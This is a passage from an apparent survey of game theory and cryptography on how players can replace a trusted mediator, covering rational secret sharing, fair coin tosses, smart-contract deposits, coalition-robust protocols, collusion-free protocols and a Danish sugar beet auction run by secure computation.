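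A player can also reveal its recommendation to the other and back up the claim by handing over every message it received and every random number it used. For example, the Chooser can name the row it picked and the number it used to disguise the entry, and the Preparer can check that these produce the number it received. Even the player who learns its recommendation last can do this. The protocol may be over by then, so it contains no instruction for how the other player should respond.

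### When the punishment is an empty threat

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin deter quitting with minmax punishment, which may also lower the punisher's payoff. If the honest player would rather avoid that loss once the other player has quit, the threat is not credible, and a quitter who realises this can ignore it.

This problem does not arise in Chicken, because when the punisher dares, the quitter's best reply is to give way, and the punisher gets 5. It does arise in the next game, which follows a construction by Hubáček and colleagues, with numbers filled in. The first player chooses a row and the second chooses a column.

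| | b0 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| a1 | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | −6, −6 |
| a2 | 1, 1 | −6, −6 | 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| a3 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | −6, −6 | 0, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (a0, b0), which gives each player a payoff of 2. In every cell of the lower right block, at least one player would gain by switching actions. If the players randomise within that block with probabilities that neither wants to change, −6 comes up so often that the first player's average payoff is below zero. That player would then switch to a0, which always gives at least 1.

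A mediator can give both players an average payoff above 2. It draws (a1, b1), (a1, b2) or (a2, b2) with probability 7/24 each, and (a2, b3), (a3, b1) or (a3, b3) with probability 1/24 each. The first player averages 53/24, or about 2.21, and the second 59/24, or about 2.46. However, a player's expected payoff depends on which action the mediator recommends.

| First player receives | Expected payoff | Second player receives | Expected payoff |
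|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 5/2 | b1 | 21/8 |
| a2 | 15/8 | b2 | 5/2 |
| a3 | 3/2 | b3 | 3/2 |

Neither player gains by disobeying. The closest case is a2, where switching to a1 would also pay 15/8.

Suppose a protocol replaces the mediator, and the first player quits after learning that it has a3, which is worth 3/2. The second player's minmax punishment is to choose b1, b2 or b3 with equal probability. The quitter would then average −1/3 from a1 and −1 from either a2 or a3, so its best reply is a0, which gives it 1. If the punishment were certain, quitting would lower its payoff from 3/2 to 1. But if the second player expects a0, it gets 1 by punishing and 2 by choosing b0. The quitter can therefore expect (a0, b0), which raises its payoff from 3/2 to 2.

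### The worst-Nash condition

A threat to play a Nash equilibrium is not empty, because neither player can do better by departing from it alone. The harshest credible punishment is therefore the Nash equilibrium that pays the cheat least. Hubáček and colleagues prove that two players can carry out a correlated equilibrium by cryptographic conversation, without empty threats, if and only if every recommendation is worth at least as much as the player's worst Nash equilibrium. In symbols, let γ be the correlated equilibrium. For each player i and every action a that γ recommends to i with positive probability,

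$$u_i(\gamma \mid a)\;\ge\;\min_{\sigma}\,u_i(\sigma),$$

where σ runs over the Nash equilibria of the original game. Strictly, the theorem is about payoffs: a pair of payoffs is within reach if some correlated equilibrium with those payoffs meets the condition.

The equal three-way draw in Chicken passes easily, because a recommendation to give way is worth 5/2 and a recommendation to dare is worth 5, while each player's worst Nash equilibrium gives that player 1. The punishment is the same as before, since it is already a Nash equilibrium for the honest player to dare and the cheat to give way. But both players have to expect this equilibrium after a breakdown, because Chicken has others that would suit the cheat better.

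The larger game has only one Nash equilibrium, which is therefore also the worst, and its payoff is 2. Three recommendations, a2, a3 and b3, are worth less than that.

When the condition holds, the players run a secure two-party computation and punish cheating by playing the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the cheater. This direction of the proof assumes oblivious transfer. The other direction uses the second move, revealing one's recommendation. Suppose a protocol leaves a player with a recommendation worth less than its worst Nash equilibrium. The player can wait for the last chance to send a message and then disclose everything it has seen, which lets the other player predict exactly how it will randomise. As with ordinary cheap talk, a stable continuation then leads to a Nash equilibrium or a mixture of them, so the player gets at least the payoff of its worst Nash equilibrium.

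In the example, a player who reveals a3 moves the game to (a0, b0). The other player has no reason to object, because its payoff is now 2, whereas under the mediator's advice it would have been 0 or 1 if a3 were played.

Some obvious repairs also fail because a player can still reveal a poor recommendation after receiving it. One repair applies when all of one player's recommendations meet the condition and some of the other's do not. The protocol advises the first player first, since that player has no reason to quit, and the other player last, when quitting no longer has any effect. Another repair releases both recommendations a little at a time, but a player can wait until the release is complete and then reveal.

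The argument only works if players can talk once more after the protocol ends. Hubáček and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that players can usually keep communicating until they act, such as by submitting a bid in an auction. They leave open whether a realistic model that blocks the last disclosure would allow more.

The players could not meet the condition by using a different draw in the larger game, which can be shown by elimination. To meet it, every recommendation would have to be worth at least 2.

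- The action a2 pays 2 only against b2, where a1 would pay 3. No acceptable draw can therefore recommend a2.
- Without a2, b3 always pays the second player less than 2. The action b2 pays 2 only against a1, where b1 would pay 3.
- With b2 and b3 gone, a1 pays 2 only against b1, where a3 would pay 3.
- The action b1 can then be paired only with a3 or a0, which pay the second player 0 and 1.

Only (a0, b0) survives when the empty threats are removed, so the players lose everything the mediator added. Hubáček and colleagues use their construction to argue that such games exist for every size from four actions per player up. The construction needs one correction, because it gives a0 a higher payoff against b1, b2 and b3 than the poor recommendation is worth. A player who received that recommendation would then switch to a0. Setting this payoff to 1, as in the table, avoids the problem.

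### What earlier results had promised

Game theorists usually exclude empty threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means the players' strategies must form an equilibrium after every possible history of moves, including histories that should never occur. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen explain in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* why this requirement does not work for players with limited computing power. Suppose one player sends f(x), where f is a one-way function, and the other wins by naming x. No efficient program wins noticeably often when x is random. But for any particular message, there is a program that wins because it has the right x written into it. Subgame perfection would require players to use the best possible program after every message, which would rule out nearly all cryptography.

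Their alternative, which is weaker than subgame perfection, rules out only empty threats. A threat is empty if a player can deviate, expect the other not to carry it out, and end up better off, provided that the play after the deviation contains no empty threats either. Blum's coin toss meets this requirement, and so does their protocol for any mixture of Nash equilibria that no other such mixture beats for both players. These mixtures always pass the worst-Nash test, because once a public lottery has selected a Nash equilibrium, each player expects that equilibrium's payoff, which cannot be below the player's worst Nash payoff. But the mixtures don't include the correlated equilibria for which players most want a mediator, those that give both players more than any Nash equilibrium does.

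In 2000, Dodis and colleagues had made the broader claim that a subgame perfect equilibrium of the extended game can achieve every "interesting" correlated equilibrium payoff, but they left the proof to a longer version of their paper. That claim is compatible with the later theorem only if "interesting" excludes payoffs such as 53/24 and 59/24. The conflict remains even though the two results use different definitions, because subgame perfection is a stricter requirement than the absence of empty threats. Beating the Nash payoff on average is also not enough to make a correlated equilibrium achievable, because a player decides whether to quit after seeing its recommendation.

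### The trouble with a known last message

The list protocol for Chicken always ends with a message in which the Preparer opens the second column. The Preparer gains nothing by withholding this message, because its own recommendation is useful only if the Chooser also follows one, and a Chooser without a recommendation will dare.

A secret is different because it can keep its value after the other party has been cut off. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) studies players who hold shares of a secret and must pool them to recover it. Each player's first priority is to learn the secret, and their second is for as few others as possible to learn it.

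Suppose recovering a secret takes three shares, and three players who hold one each are supposed to announce them at the same moment. If the other two announce theirs, a player who stays silent learns the secret alone. If at least one of the others stays silent, the player can't recover the secret whether or not they announce their own share. Silence therefore weakly dominates announcing, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better, so players who reason this way all stay silent.

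Adding more rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. In the last round, no player can expect anything in return for useful information, so no player sends any. The round before it then becomes the last one that matters, so no player sends useful information there either, and so on back to the first round. Cooperation fails for the same reason in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the players know the number of repetitions.

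Halpern and Teague prove this for every secret-sharing procedure with a known limit on its length, provided that players discard weakly dominated strategies and keep discarding any that become weakly dominated as a result. The result also covers secure multiparty computation of any function whose value varies with the inputs, and all the standard protocols had such a limit. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, trace a related impossibility to the fact that punishment must stop working at some point in a protocol of bounded length.

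### Hiding the round that counts

The remedy is to hide from the players which round will reveal the secret. In the simplest version from Halpern and Teague, three players each toss a fair coin and send their shares if it lands heads. They then reveal their coins. If someone with heads withheld a share, everyone stops for good. Otherwise, if the players have not yet recovered the secret, the dealer who issued the shares sends new ones and they try again.

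Consider a player with heads who thinks of withholding its share. The other two both have heads with probability 1/4, and in that case the player learns the secret alone. With probability 3/4 it gives itself away and nobody learns anything. It therefore has no reason to withhold as long as

$$\tfrac14\,u(\text{alone})+\tfrac34\,u(\text{nobody})\;<\;u(\text{everyone}).$$

If the secret is worth 1 to a player when everyone learns it and 0 when nobody does, learning it alone must be worth less than 4.

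This version fails when exactly two coins land heads. The player with tails receives two shares and already holds the third, so it learns the secret while the others do not, and it has no reason to continue. In the corrected version, the players run a small secure computation that reveals only whether the number of heads is odd. A player sends its share only if the number is odd and its own coin landed heads. With three heads, everyone learns the secret. With one head, one player sends its share and nobody learns the secret. With two heads or none, nobody sends a share.

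The coins can also be biased. If each lands heads with probability α, a player who is due to send its share is in the three-heads case with probability

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

Suppose a player gets 1 by being honest and 5 by learning the secret alone. Cheating is then unprofitable if five times the probability of a cheat learning the secret alone is less than 1, which means α must be below 1/3. At α = 1/4, that probability is 1/10, so a cheat expects only 1/2. The protocol is slow, with an expected 5/α³ rounds, or 320 at this α. The designer also has to know roughly what the secret is worth to each player, because at α = 1/4 the scheme fails for anyone who values learning it alone at more than 10.

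Gordon and Katz (2006), in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited*, show that two players can share a secret in this way, which Halpern and Teague had believed impossible. The impossibility proof had assumed that the dealer always hands out valid shares of the real secret. In the new scheme, the dealer does so only with probability β in each round. In the other rounds, the shares combine to a value that cannot be the secret, so the players can recognise a fake, but only after pooling their shares. A player gains from withholding only if it does so in the real round. With the same payoffs as before, it expects 5β from withholding and 1 from continuing, so β must be less than 1/5. At β = 1/6, the players need six rounds on average. Gordon and Katz also show how the players can do without the dealer after the initial handout.

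Abraham and colleagues prove that the expected length of a two-player protocol must in general depend on the payoffs. In this example, the more a player would gain by learning the secret alone, the rarer the real rounds have to be, so the protocol takes longer on average.

These schemes also require the players to send their shares at exactly the same time. If one can wait for the other's message, it can check whether the round is real before replying. Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache remove this requirement in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks*. Their dealer picks the real round in advance and gives each player the secret in scrambled form. The other player's message in the real round unscrambles it, while messages from other rounds produce meaningless values. The players learn that a round was real only in the following round, so by the time one player knows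 it has the secret, the other has it too.

The delay works only if the players can't recognise the secret by other means. If the secret is a password, for example, a player can try each candidate as it arrives and stop when one works. Fuchsbauer and colleagues note that every scheme without simultaneous messages has this weakness.

They also use a stricter test of whether a protocol is stable. A test based on discarding weakly dominated strategies accepted at least one intuitively bad protocol, so they require every detectable deviation to lower the deviator's payoff, apart from negligible amounts. Their protocol allows a player only one legitimate message at each point, which also keeps players from hiding signals to each other in their choice of message.

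### The limit on fair coin tosses

All of these results assume that players respond to incentives. Without that assumption, two parties cannot guarantee that either both get their output or neither does. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that they cannot even guarantee a fair coin toss, whatever computational assumptions they make. In any two-party coin-tossing protocol with r rounds, one party can bias the other's result by at least an amount proportional to 1/r by choosing when to quit.

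Each party needs a fallback result in case the other quits. At the start, the two fallbacks are independent, so they agree only half the time. By the end they must agree. If the protocol has r rounds, some round must raise the chance of agreement by order 1/r, and a party can bias the outcome by quitting around that point. More rounds reduce the bias but never make it negligible in the cryptographic sense. Protocols that release a secret gradually have a similar weakness, since the advantage of quitting also shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

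Blum's coin toss avoids the limit only if quitting counts as losing. Suppose Alice hears Bob's guess, sees that she has lost and hangs up. If Bob then tosses a coin of his own, Alice gets a second chance, and her probability of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If Bob instead takes the car they were tossing for, she gains nothing by hanging up. This rule works because both players know which result each of them wants. A game with known payoffs provides the same information, which is why the players in Chicken can toss a coin with negligible bias even though cryptography alone can't guarantee a fair one.

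### Deposits in place of secret advice

Another approach is to have the players put money at risk. Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. Both players pay a deposit into the contract, which then draws a pair of actions, one recommended to each player, and publishes both. The players then choose their actions in the real game, which the contract can't observe. Afterward, each sends the contract a confirmation bit, 1 if the other player followed the recommendation and 0 if not. The contract returns a player's deposit if the other reports 1 and destroys it if the other reports 0.

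The deposit has to outweigh anything a player might gain by disobeying. For player i, it is

$$d_i=\max_{a}\,u_i(a)\;-\;\min_{a\,\in\,\text{advice}}u_i(a)\;+\;1,$$

where the maximum covers every outcome of the game and the minimum covers only those that the contract might advise. Their version of Chicken pays each player 6 if both give way and nothing if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If the contract may advise any outcome except (D,D), the deposit is 7 − 2 + 1, or 6. A player who disobeys ends up with at most 7 − 6, or 1, which is less than the worst advised payoff of 2. If the contract always advises (C,C), the formula gives a deposit of only 2, though the worked example in the paper uses 10.

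The threat of this punishment is credible because reporting a cheat costs the honest player nothing. If the contract destroyed both deposits whenever someone complained, players would keep quiet to protect their own money, and cheats would go unpunished.

Deposits can also give players higher payoffs than private advice can. When the contract always advises (C,C), each player gets 6, while the most that a mediator without enforcement power can give both players is 5 1/4. In the four-action game, the contract could take a deposit of 2 from each player and toss a public coin between (a1, b1) and (a1, b2). Each player would then average 5/2, which is more than either gets from the mediator's secret draw and more than the 2 each gets with only credible threats.

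Because the players see the full advice, the contract can advise only Pareto optimal outcomes, where neither player can gain without the other losing. If it advised both players to dare, they could agree to give way instead, each falsely report that the other obeyed, and collect their deposits. Hubáček and Yeo prove that for any probability distribution over Pareto optimal outcomes, following the advice and reporting honestly is a subgame perfect equilibrium that the players would not jointly abandon.

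The scheme does not keep the advice secret. The deposits keep the players obedient without secrecy, but anyone who can read the contract's output knows what both players are supposed to do. The scheme therefore can't replace a mediator when the players need to hide their plans from outsiders or from each other. (The two blockchain protocols from 2025 do keep the advice private, but they need heavier cryptography.) The contract also needs a trusted source of public randomness, and the players must send their confirmations simultaneously. Hubáček and Yeo suggest encrypting the confirmations with time-lock puzzles, which take a known amount of computing time to open, so that neither player can read the other's in time to react.

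The confirmation bits create a new danger because they give each player control over the other's deposit. After the game, one player could threaten to report 0 unless the other pays. This threat is weak on its own because the victim has no assurance that paying will save the deposit. But the extortionist can make it credible with the same kind of commitment that secures the deposits, by writing a second smart contract that locks up some of its own money and releases it only if it keeps its word.

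The victim can threaten the extortionist in return, because the extortionist's locked money now depends on what the victim does. In Hubáček and Yeo's analysis, the victim comes out ahead if the extortionist has no more money than the victim. They assume that the players start with only enough money for their deposits and can go to court at a known cost. Under those assumptions, the scheme is safe from extortion exactly when every advised outcome pays both players the same. In Chicken, the contract can therefore safely advise only (C,C). If it may also advise one player to dare, that player finishes with 7 and the other with 2, and the richer player can extort up to roughly the other's cost of going to court.

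## What changes with many players, coalitions and private information?

Two players who only talk cannot imitate a mediator's private advice, because both know every message they exchange. With three players, two can exchange messages that the third never sees. With four, the group can also recover when one of them lies. Neither ability requires an unproven assumption about computing.

### Finding the false share

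In the earlier example of secret sharing, the line 5 + 3x, with arithmetic wrapping round at 11, gave three parties the shares 8, 0 and 3 of the secret 5. If they pool their shares and party 3 announces 7 instead of 3, the three points no longer lie on one line, which shows that somebody lied. But parties 1 and 2's shares give the secret as 5, parties 1 and 3's give 3, and parties 2 and 3's give 8, so the shares don't reveal who lied.

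A fourth party would hold the share 6. The points for 8, 0 and 6 lie on the original line, and no other line passes through three of the four points, so the parties can discard the 7 and recover 5. This always works against one liar because a wrong line crosses the right one at most once, so it can pass through at most one honest point and the false one.

If k parties may lie, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k, so that k shares together reveal nothing about the secret. With more than 3k parties, at least 2k + 1 shares are correct and fit the dealer's polynomial. Any other polynomial of degree at most k fits no more than 2k shares, k correct ones and the k false ones, so the dealer's polynomial can be identified.

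Two parties can't multiply two secrets by multiplying their shares. When each secret is shared as points on a line, the products of the shares lie on a parabola. It takes three points to determine a parabola, and two parties have only two.

### Bárány's draw for four players

Bárány's 1992 paper established the limit on what two players can achieve by talking, and also showed how four players can draw private advice. *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information* (Laclau, Vida and Azacis, 2024) restates the four-player protocol. The players start from an agreed list of rows, as in the list protocol for two.

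Players 2 and 4 privately agree on a random row, e. Players 1 and 3 privately agree on a random shuffle of the row numbers, ε. Applying ε to e gives the chosen row, so no single player knows it. Players 3 and 4 also share a second shuffle, γ, which hides the row from player 1. Player 1 receives the chosen row's new number under γ and a table that lists player 1's action for each new number. Player 1 can then look up its action without learning the original row. The other three players get their advice in the same way.

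After the opening choices, every message reaches its recipient from two senders, so the recipient notices at once if one of them lies. However, the protocol protects only against players acting alone. Players 1 and 2 know ε and e between them, so they could work out everyone's advice by colluding.

Bárány's result covers games without private information. In 1990, Françoise Forges published a mechanism that extends it to games in which players have types to report.

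### Coalitions and players with unknown aims

Two players can sometimes gain by deviating together from a Nash equilibrium. In an example from *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, each player chooses 0 or 1. If at most one player chooses 1, everyone gets nothing. If two or more do, they get 1 each and the rest lose 1. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium because no player gains by switching alone, but any two gain by switching together, and online those two may be one person with two accounts.

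Abraham and colleagues allow for coalitions of up to k players who want higher payoffs, and for up to t others whose aims nobody knows. The t players may be malicious or faulty, or may simply want something the designer didn't think of. A set of strategies σ is (k,t)-robust if it meets two conditions. Whatever a group T of at most t players does, written τ, it cannot lower the payoff of anyone outside the group:

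$$u_i(\sigma_{-T},\tau_T)\;\ge\;u_i(\sigma)\qquad\text{for every } i\notin T.$$

And no coalition K of at most k other players can find a joint deviation, even with T's help, that gives every member i of K more than it would get by staying loyal:

$$u_i(\sigma_{-(K\cup T)},\tau_{K\cup T})\;>\;u_i(\sigma_{-T},\tau_T).$$

The deviators may pool their types and talk to each other in private. With k = 1 and t = 0, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. A stricter version, with the same thresholds, requires that no member of the coalition gain. It suits cases where one player controls the others.

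### How many players it takes

Suppose a mediator can achieve some (k,t)-robust outcome among n players. The table shows when the players can achieve it without the mediator. In every row, pairs of players have private channels. "Small error" means that a player may gain ε by deviating, where the designer can make ε as small as desired.

| Players | What else they need | Match with the mediator | Fewest players, k = 1, t = 0 | Fewest players, k = 1, t = 1 |
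|---|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | Exact | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | A punishment and known payoffs | Exact | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | Broadcast | Small error | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | Cryptography | Small error | 2 | 5 |
| n > k + t | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | Small error | 2 | 3 |

At or below each of the first four thresholds, Abraham and colleagues construct a game in which the means listed in that row are not enough. Other games of the same size may still be manageable. (At or below k + t, there might be no loyal player left to protect.)

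In this table, a punishment is a way for the remaining players to make up to k + t deviators worse off than they would be with the mediator. It need not be credible. It can exist only if n exceeds k + 2t, because otherwise t players would be enough to carry it out, and robustness means that t players can't hurt the rest.

Broadcast matters because private channels let a liar tell different people different things. Suppose A tells B that its number is 0 and tells C that it is 1. When B tells C what A said, C can't tell whether A sent two versions or B is misquoting A. Computer scientists use the term Byzantine agreement for the task of settling on a common value in such conditions. Abraham and colleagues prove several of their lower bounds by showing that a replacement for the mediator would solve a version of this task that no protocol can solve.

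On a broadcast channel, everyone receives the same message. Digital signatures also help, since B can show C the message that A signed, but C has to know which key belongs to A. C can look this up in a directory called a public-key infrastructure. The players can set up the directory as they go along if there are more than k + 3t of them. Otherwise it has to exist beforehand, and whoever runs it could list a false key and sign messages in someone else's name. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this moves trust from the mediator to the directory. They think people on the internet, where alliances change quickly, may find a directory easier to trust and use than a mediator.

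With one deviator and nobody of unknown aims, the table gives these results:

- Two players need cryptography and must accept a small error, as in the list protocol.
- Three players can match the mediator exactly if they have a punishment, or approximately if they have broadcast or cryptography. With none of these, some games have no replacement for the mediator, even an approximate one. Bárány had proved a weaker version of this, which ruled out only exact replacements.
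- Four players can match the mediator exactly and in a fixed number of rounds. The same protocol works whatever the payoffs are.

### Why three players cannot fix the number of rounds

Abraham and colleagues prove that three players with a punishment sometimes need a conversation with no fixed limit. In their game, each player holds one share of a secret bit, and any two shares reveal it. Each player then names a bit. If all are right, each gets 1. A player who is wrong loses 3, and a player who is right when someone else is wrong gets 2.

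A mediator collects the shares and tells everyone the secret if the shares fit together, or 0 if they don't. A player gains nothing by lying to the mediator, because the liar then has to guess the secret. Naming 1 gains 2 or loses 3 with equal probability, an average of −1/2, and naming 0 yields −1.

Suppose the players replace the mediator with a conversation that always ends by a known round. Then there is a last round that some player, say player 1, may enter without knowing the secret. If player 2's messages in that round fit one value of the secret and player 3's fit the other, player 1 can't tell which of them is lying, as in the puzzle of the three shares. However player 1 resolves such conflicts, it will sometimes be wrong, and either player 2 or player 3 can profit by creating one. The liar still learns the secret from the others' honest messages, and by then they can no longer punish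 it effectively.

If the conversation can go on indefinitely, the players can hide which round matters, as in rational secret sharing. The expected number of rounds then stays constant.

The theorem exposed an error in a well-known 2003 result by Elchanan Ben-Porath. His protocol for three or more players with a punishment always ended after a fixed number of rounds, and no such protocol can work for every three-player game. His claim still holds for Nash equilibrium, because Abraham and colleagues prove it with a protocol that has no fixed limit on rounds. In 2021 Ben-Porath showed that a small change repairs his proof for four or more players.

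### What to believe after a broken message

Equilibria within these thresholds can still rely on empty threats. Sequential equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring each player to act optimally at every point in the game, including points that should never occur. The optimal action at those points depends on what the player believes has happened. These beliefs must be ones the player could reach if everyone occasionally made mistakes and the mistakes became ever rarer.

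For individual deviators, Dino Gerardi had shown in 2004 that five players are enough. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* reduces this to four, and proves that more than 3k players are enough against coalitions of k. The protocol handles private information as well:

1. Each player picks a random number between 1 and N, and splits both this number and its type into shares for all the players.
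2. The players compute with the shares. Their random numbers, added up and wrapped round at N, decide the draw, and the types determine the probabilities. The results are the recommended actions, still in shares.
3. Every player sends each other player its share of that player's action.
4. A player follows its recommendation if at least 2k + 1 of the shares it has received agree on it.

The draw is fair if at least one player honestly chooses a random number. As long as at most k players deviate, the others always finish with the right recommendations, so no coalition of k or fewer players gains by deviating. The difficulty is deciding what a coalition should do if it has followed the rules and still receives a message that makes no sense.

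Suppose four players each choose a number from 1 to 4. Each player gets 1 if the group chooses at most two different numbers, and 0 otherwise. A mediator tells each player to choose a different number. A single player who disobeys gains nothing, because the other three still choose different numbers. But a player who receives a garbled message may suspect that the fault has also led two of the others to choose the same number. If the player can guess that number, they should choose it too.

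In the proof, the players have "k-paranoid" beliefs. Any coalition of up to k players that receives a strange message believes that the others lied to it but were honest among themselves, and that the lies were random and contain no information. It therefore expects the others to finish correctly whatever it does, so its best course is to carry on.

All possible coalitions must be able to hold such beliefs at once, which is impossible if all mistakes are equally rare. A player who receives four strange messages might think it more likely that a single early lie between two other players caused all four. The proof therefore makes early lies so much rarer than late ones that any number of late lies is more likely than one early lie. The paper's figures are based on at most n lies in a round, although n players can tell n(n − 1), but a steeper difference between rounds fixes this. Sequential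 equilibrium requires only that suitable beliefs exist, so real players who suspected a wider fault might not carry on.

Laclau and colleagues also get a result for four players, but their players hold different beliefs about who deviated. The players run 11 protocols side by side. One is a version of Bárány's, six each keep a different pair from talking directly, and four each keep a different player silent. If someone cheats, the players use a protocol that the cheating left intact. If none of the first seven is intact, they compare records to identify the cheater and use the protocol in which that player was silent. The players assume that only one of them deviated in the main part of the conversation, which seems more natural than each believing that everyone else lied only to them.

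### When messages can be late

The results so far assume that every message arrives before the next round begins. If messages can take any length of time, a player who hears nothing can't tell whether the sender kept silent or the network is slow. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* shows that more than 4k players are then enough to replace the mediator, and an earlier lower bound shows that 4k are too few.

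For example, one of four players is a cheat who has a secret to share but sends shares to only two of the others. Three players, including the cheat, confirm that they have their shares. The group has to go ahead without the fourth, who might be the cheat, refusing to answer. When they later pool the shares, they have two true ones and a false one, and they can't tell which is false, just as in the three-party case. With five players, they would have three true shares and could find the false one.

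Delay creates other ways to cheat. In an online second-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, a seller who sees the top bid arrive can submit a fake one just below it. If the result depends on the order in which messages arrive, a player may also profit by influencing whoever controls the network. A stable protocol for this setting must therefore give each player the same expected payoff whatever the order of delivery.

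### How much a mediator is worth

*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) measures what a mediator adds when players can talk for as long as they like but have no cryptography. The games have a sender who knows the state of the world and a receiver who chooses an action. The value of mediation is the best result in any equilibrium with a mediator divided by the best result in any equilibrium without one.

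If the receiver has only two actions, the value is 1 for both players, so they gain nothing from the mediator. The mediator can still affect a third party. In one example, the third party benefits only from an outcome that neither player wants. That outcome never occurs if the players talk directly, but it occurs a quarter of the time in an equilibrium with a mediator.

With three actions, the mediator can help both players. Suppose the state is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. The sender gets 1 if the action matches the state, and the receiver gets 1 if the action is one higher, with 0 following 2. A mediator asks the sender for the state and recommends one of the two players' favourite actions at random. Each player then averages 1/2. The sender can't do better by lying, and the receiver can't tell whose favourite it has been given. Arieli and colleagues prove that both players always get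 less than 1/2 by talking directly. They can get 1/3 by ignoring each other, so the mediator raises their payoffs by at most half.

The mediator is unnecessary when there are three or more informed senders, or two if the players have a punishment. Including the receiver, there are at least four players in the first case and three in the second, which are the thresholds in the table.

### Signals hidden in the protocol

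Replacing a mediator with a cryptographic protocol also gives the players a chance to collude. A mediator can keep them in separate rooms, but a protocol requires them to exchange long strings of random numbers. In the encryption scheme from the list protocol, with 21 as the key, a player can encrypt C as 1, 4 or 16. Two poker players could agree beforehand that 4 means "I have an ace", and everyone else would see an ordinary encrypted message.

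*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) describes the difficulty of preventing collusion as a near-paradox. Every secure protocol needs randomness, but nobody can detect hidden signals in messages that contain enough of it. Earlier work on secure computation avoided the issue by assuming that dishonest players could communicate in secret anyway.

Their solution prevents the signals instead of detecting them. In the first phase, before anyone has seen a card, the players exchange messages to generate all the randomness they will need. They can hide signals in these messages, but only to share what they could have told each other before the game. In the second phase, all messages are public, and once a player has chosen its move, there is exactly one message it can send without making the honest players stop the game. The players also use a special kind of zero-knowledge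 proof that allows only one acceptable proof of each statement.

At the end of the first phase, every player puts an unpredictable string for each of the others in a sealed physical envelope. All the envelopes are on the table before anyone receives one, and each player's secret key depends on the strings it receives. If a player generated its own key instead, it could tell an accomplice the key in advance, and the accomplice could then read information in the player's proofs that should stay hidden. With the envelopes, an accomplice can't know what an honest player wrote, and by the time the recipient reads it, the recipient has no private way to pass it on.

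Lepinski and colleagues prove that public messages alone are not enough for some games. Their method works only for finite games in which everyone sees every move. Poker qualifies if players announce which cards they are replacing, but not if they reveal only how many. The method doesn't stop players from signaling by winking, coughing or timing their messages.

### Envelopes and ballot boxes

Hidden signals can change a game even if nobody breaks a rule. In *Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design*, Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski give an example with two equally likely situations that only the first player can tell apart. In one, both players get 2 if the first chooses U and the second chooses L. In the other, both get 1 if the first chooses D and the second chooses R. Otherwise they get nothing. If the players can't communicate, the second player's best equilibrium is always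 to choose L, which gives each player 1 on average. A one-bit signal from the first player raises this to 1 1/2. The signal harms nobody in this game, but bidders who can signal to each other in an auction may profit at the seller's expense.

Izmalkov and colleagues therefore want the replacement to create no new equilibria. Each player first commits to an input of its choice. After that, all but one of its possible actions at each turn abort the game, and a player who aborts pays a large fine. The players use envelopes, larger envelopes that hold up to five smaller ones, and a ballot box that randomly shuffles envelopes. Lepinski and Micali (2005) had shown in *The Security Power of the Ballot Box* that players with ballots and a ballot box can compute any function securely, however many of them collude and however much computing power they have.

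As a simple example, two people can use envelopes to compute whether both would accept a deal, without revealing a yes if only one of them would. Someone lays out four envelopes in a square, with a row for each of the first person's possible answers and a column for each of the second's. Only the envelope where both answer yes contains "deal". The first person secretly moves the row for their answer to the top, and the second secretly moves the column for theirs to the left. They then open only the top left envelope.

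This layout soon becomes impossible. If each person's answer is 150 bits long, it needs 2³⁰⁰ envelopes, more than the number of particles in the universe. *Perfect Implementation* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2010) instead represents each bit by five envelopes containing numbers from 1 to 5. It gives sequences of shuffles and openings that carry out basic operations on these bits without revealing them, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of steps in the computation. One person does the shuffling and opening in public, where the players can check every action. The players do nothing after handing in their envelopes, so they have no opportunity to signal.

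In that version everyone learns the same result, but a mediator who gives private advice needs to tell each player something different. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2008) use a variant of the ballot box to achieve correlated equilibrium exactly.

The survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* notes that computer networks cannot provide physical devices such as sealed envelopes or ballot boxes. A message in a sealed envelope stays private to its recipient even if the recipient and an accomplice shared all their secrets beforehand. On a public network, an accomplice who has the recipient's keys can read whatever the recipient can. The ballot box therefore suits people in one room, where they could also watch each other for secret signals such as winks.

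### Sugar beets in Denmark

Distant participants have to settle for weaker guarantees, but these can still be useful. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft et al., 2009) describes a January 2008 auction in which about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts for growing sugar beets using secure multiparty computation. If Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed the beets, had seen a farmer's bids, it would have learned how profitable the crop was for that farmer and could have exploited this in later negotiations.

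Three servers took the place of an auctioneer. Danisco ran one, the growers' association ran another, and the research project that built the system ran the third. Each farmer's computer split the bids into three shares and encrypted one for each server. The servers then spent about half an hour computing the price at which supply met demand.

The system relied on the servers following their instructions and on no two of them pooling their shares. A farmer who distrusted Danisco therefore had to trust both the association and the researchers not to give Danisco their shares.

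## Can someone be bound to a rule that nobody else ever sees?

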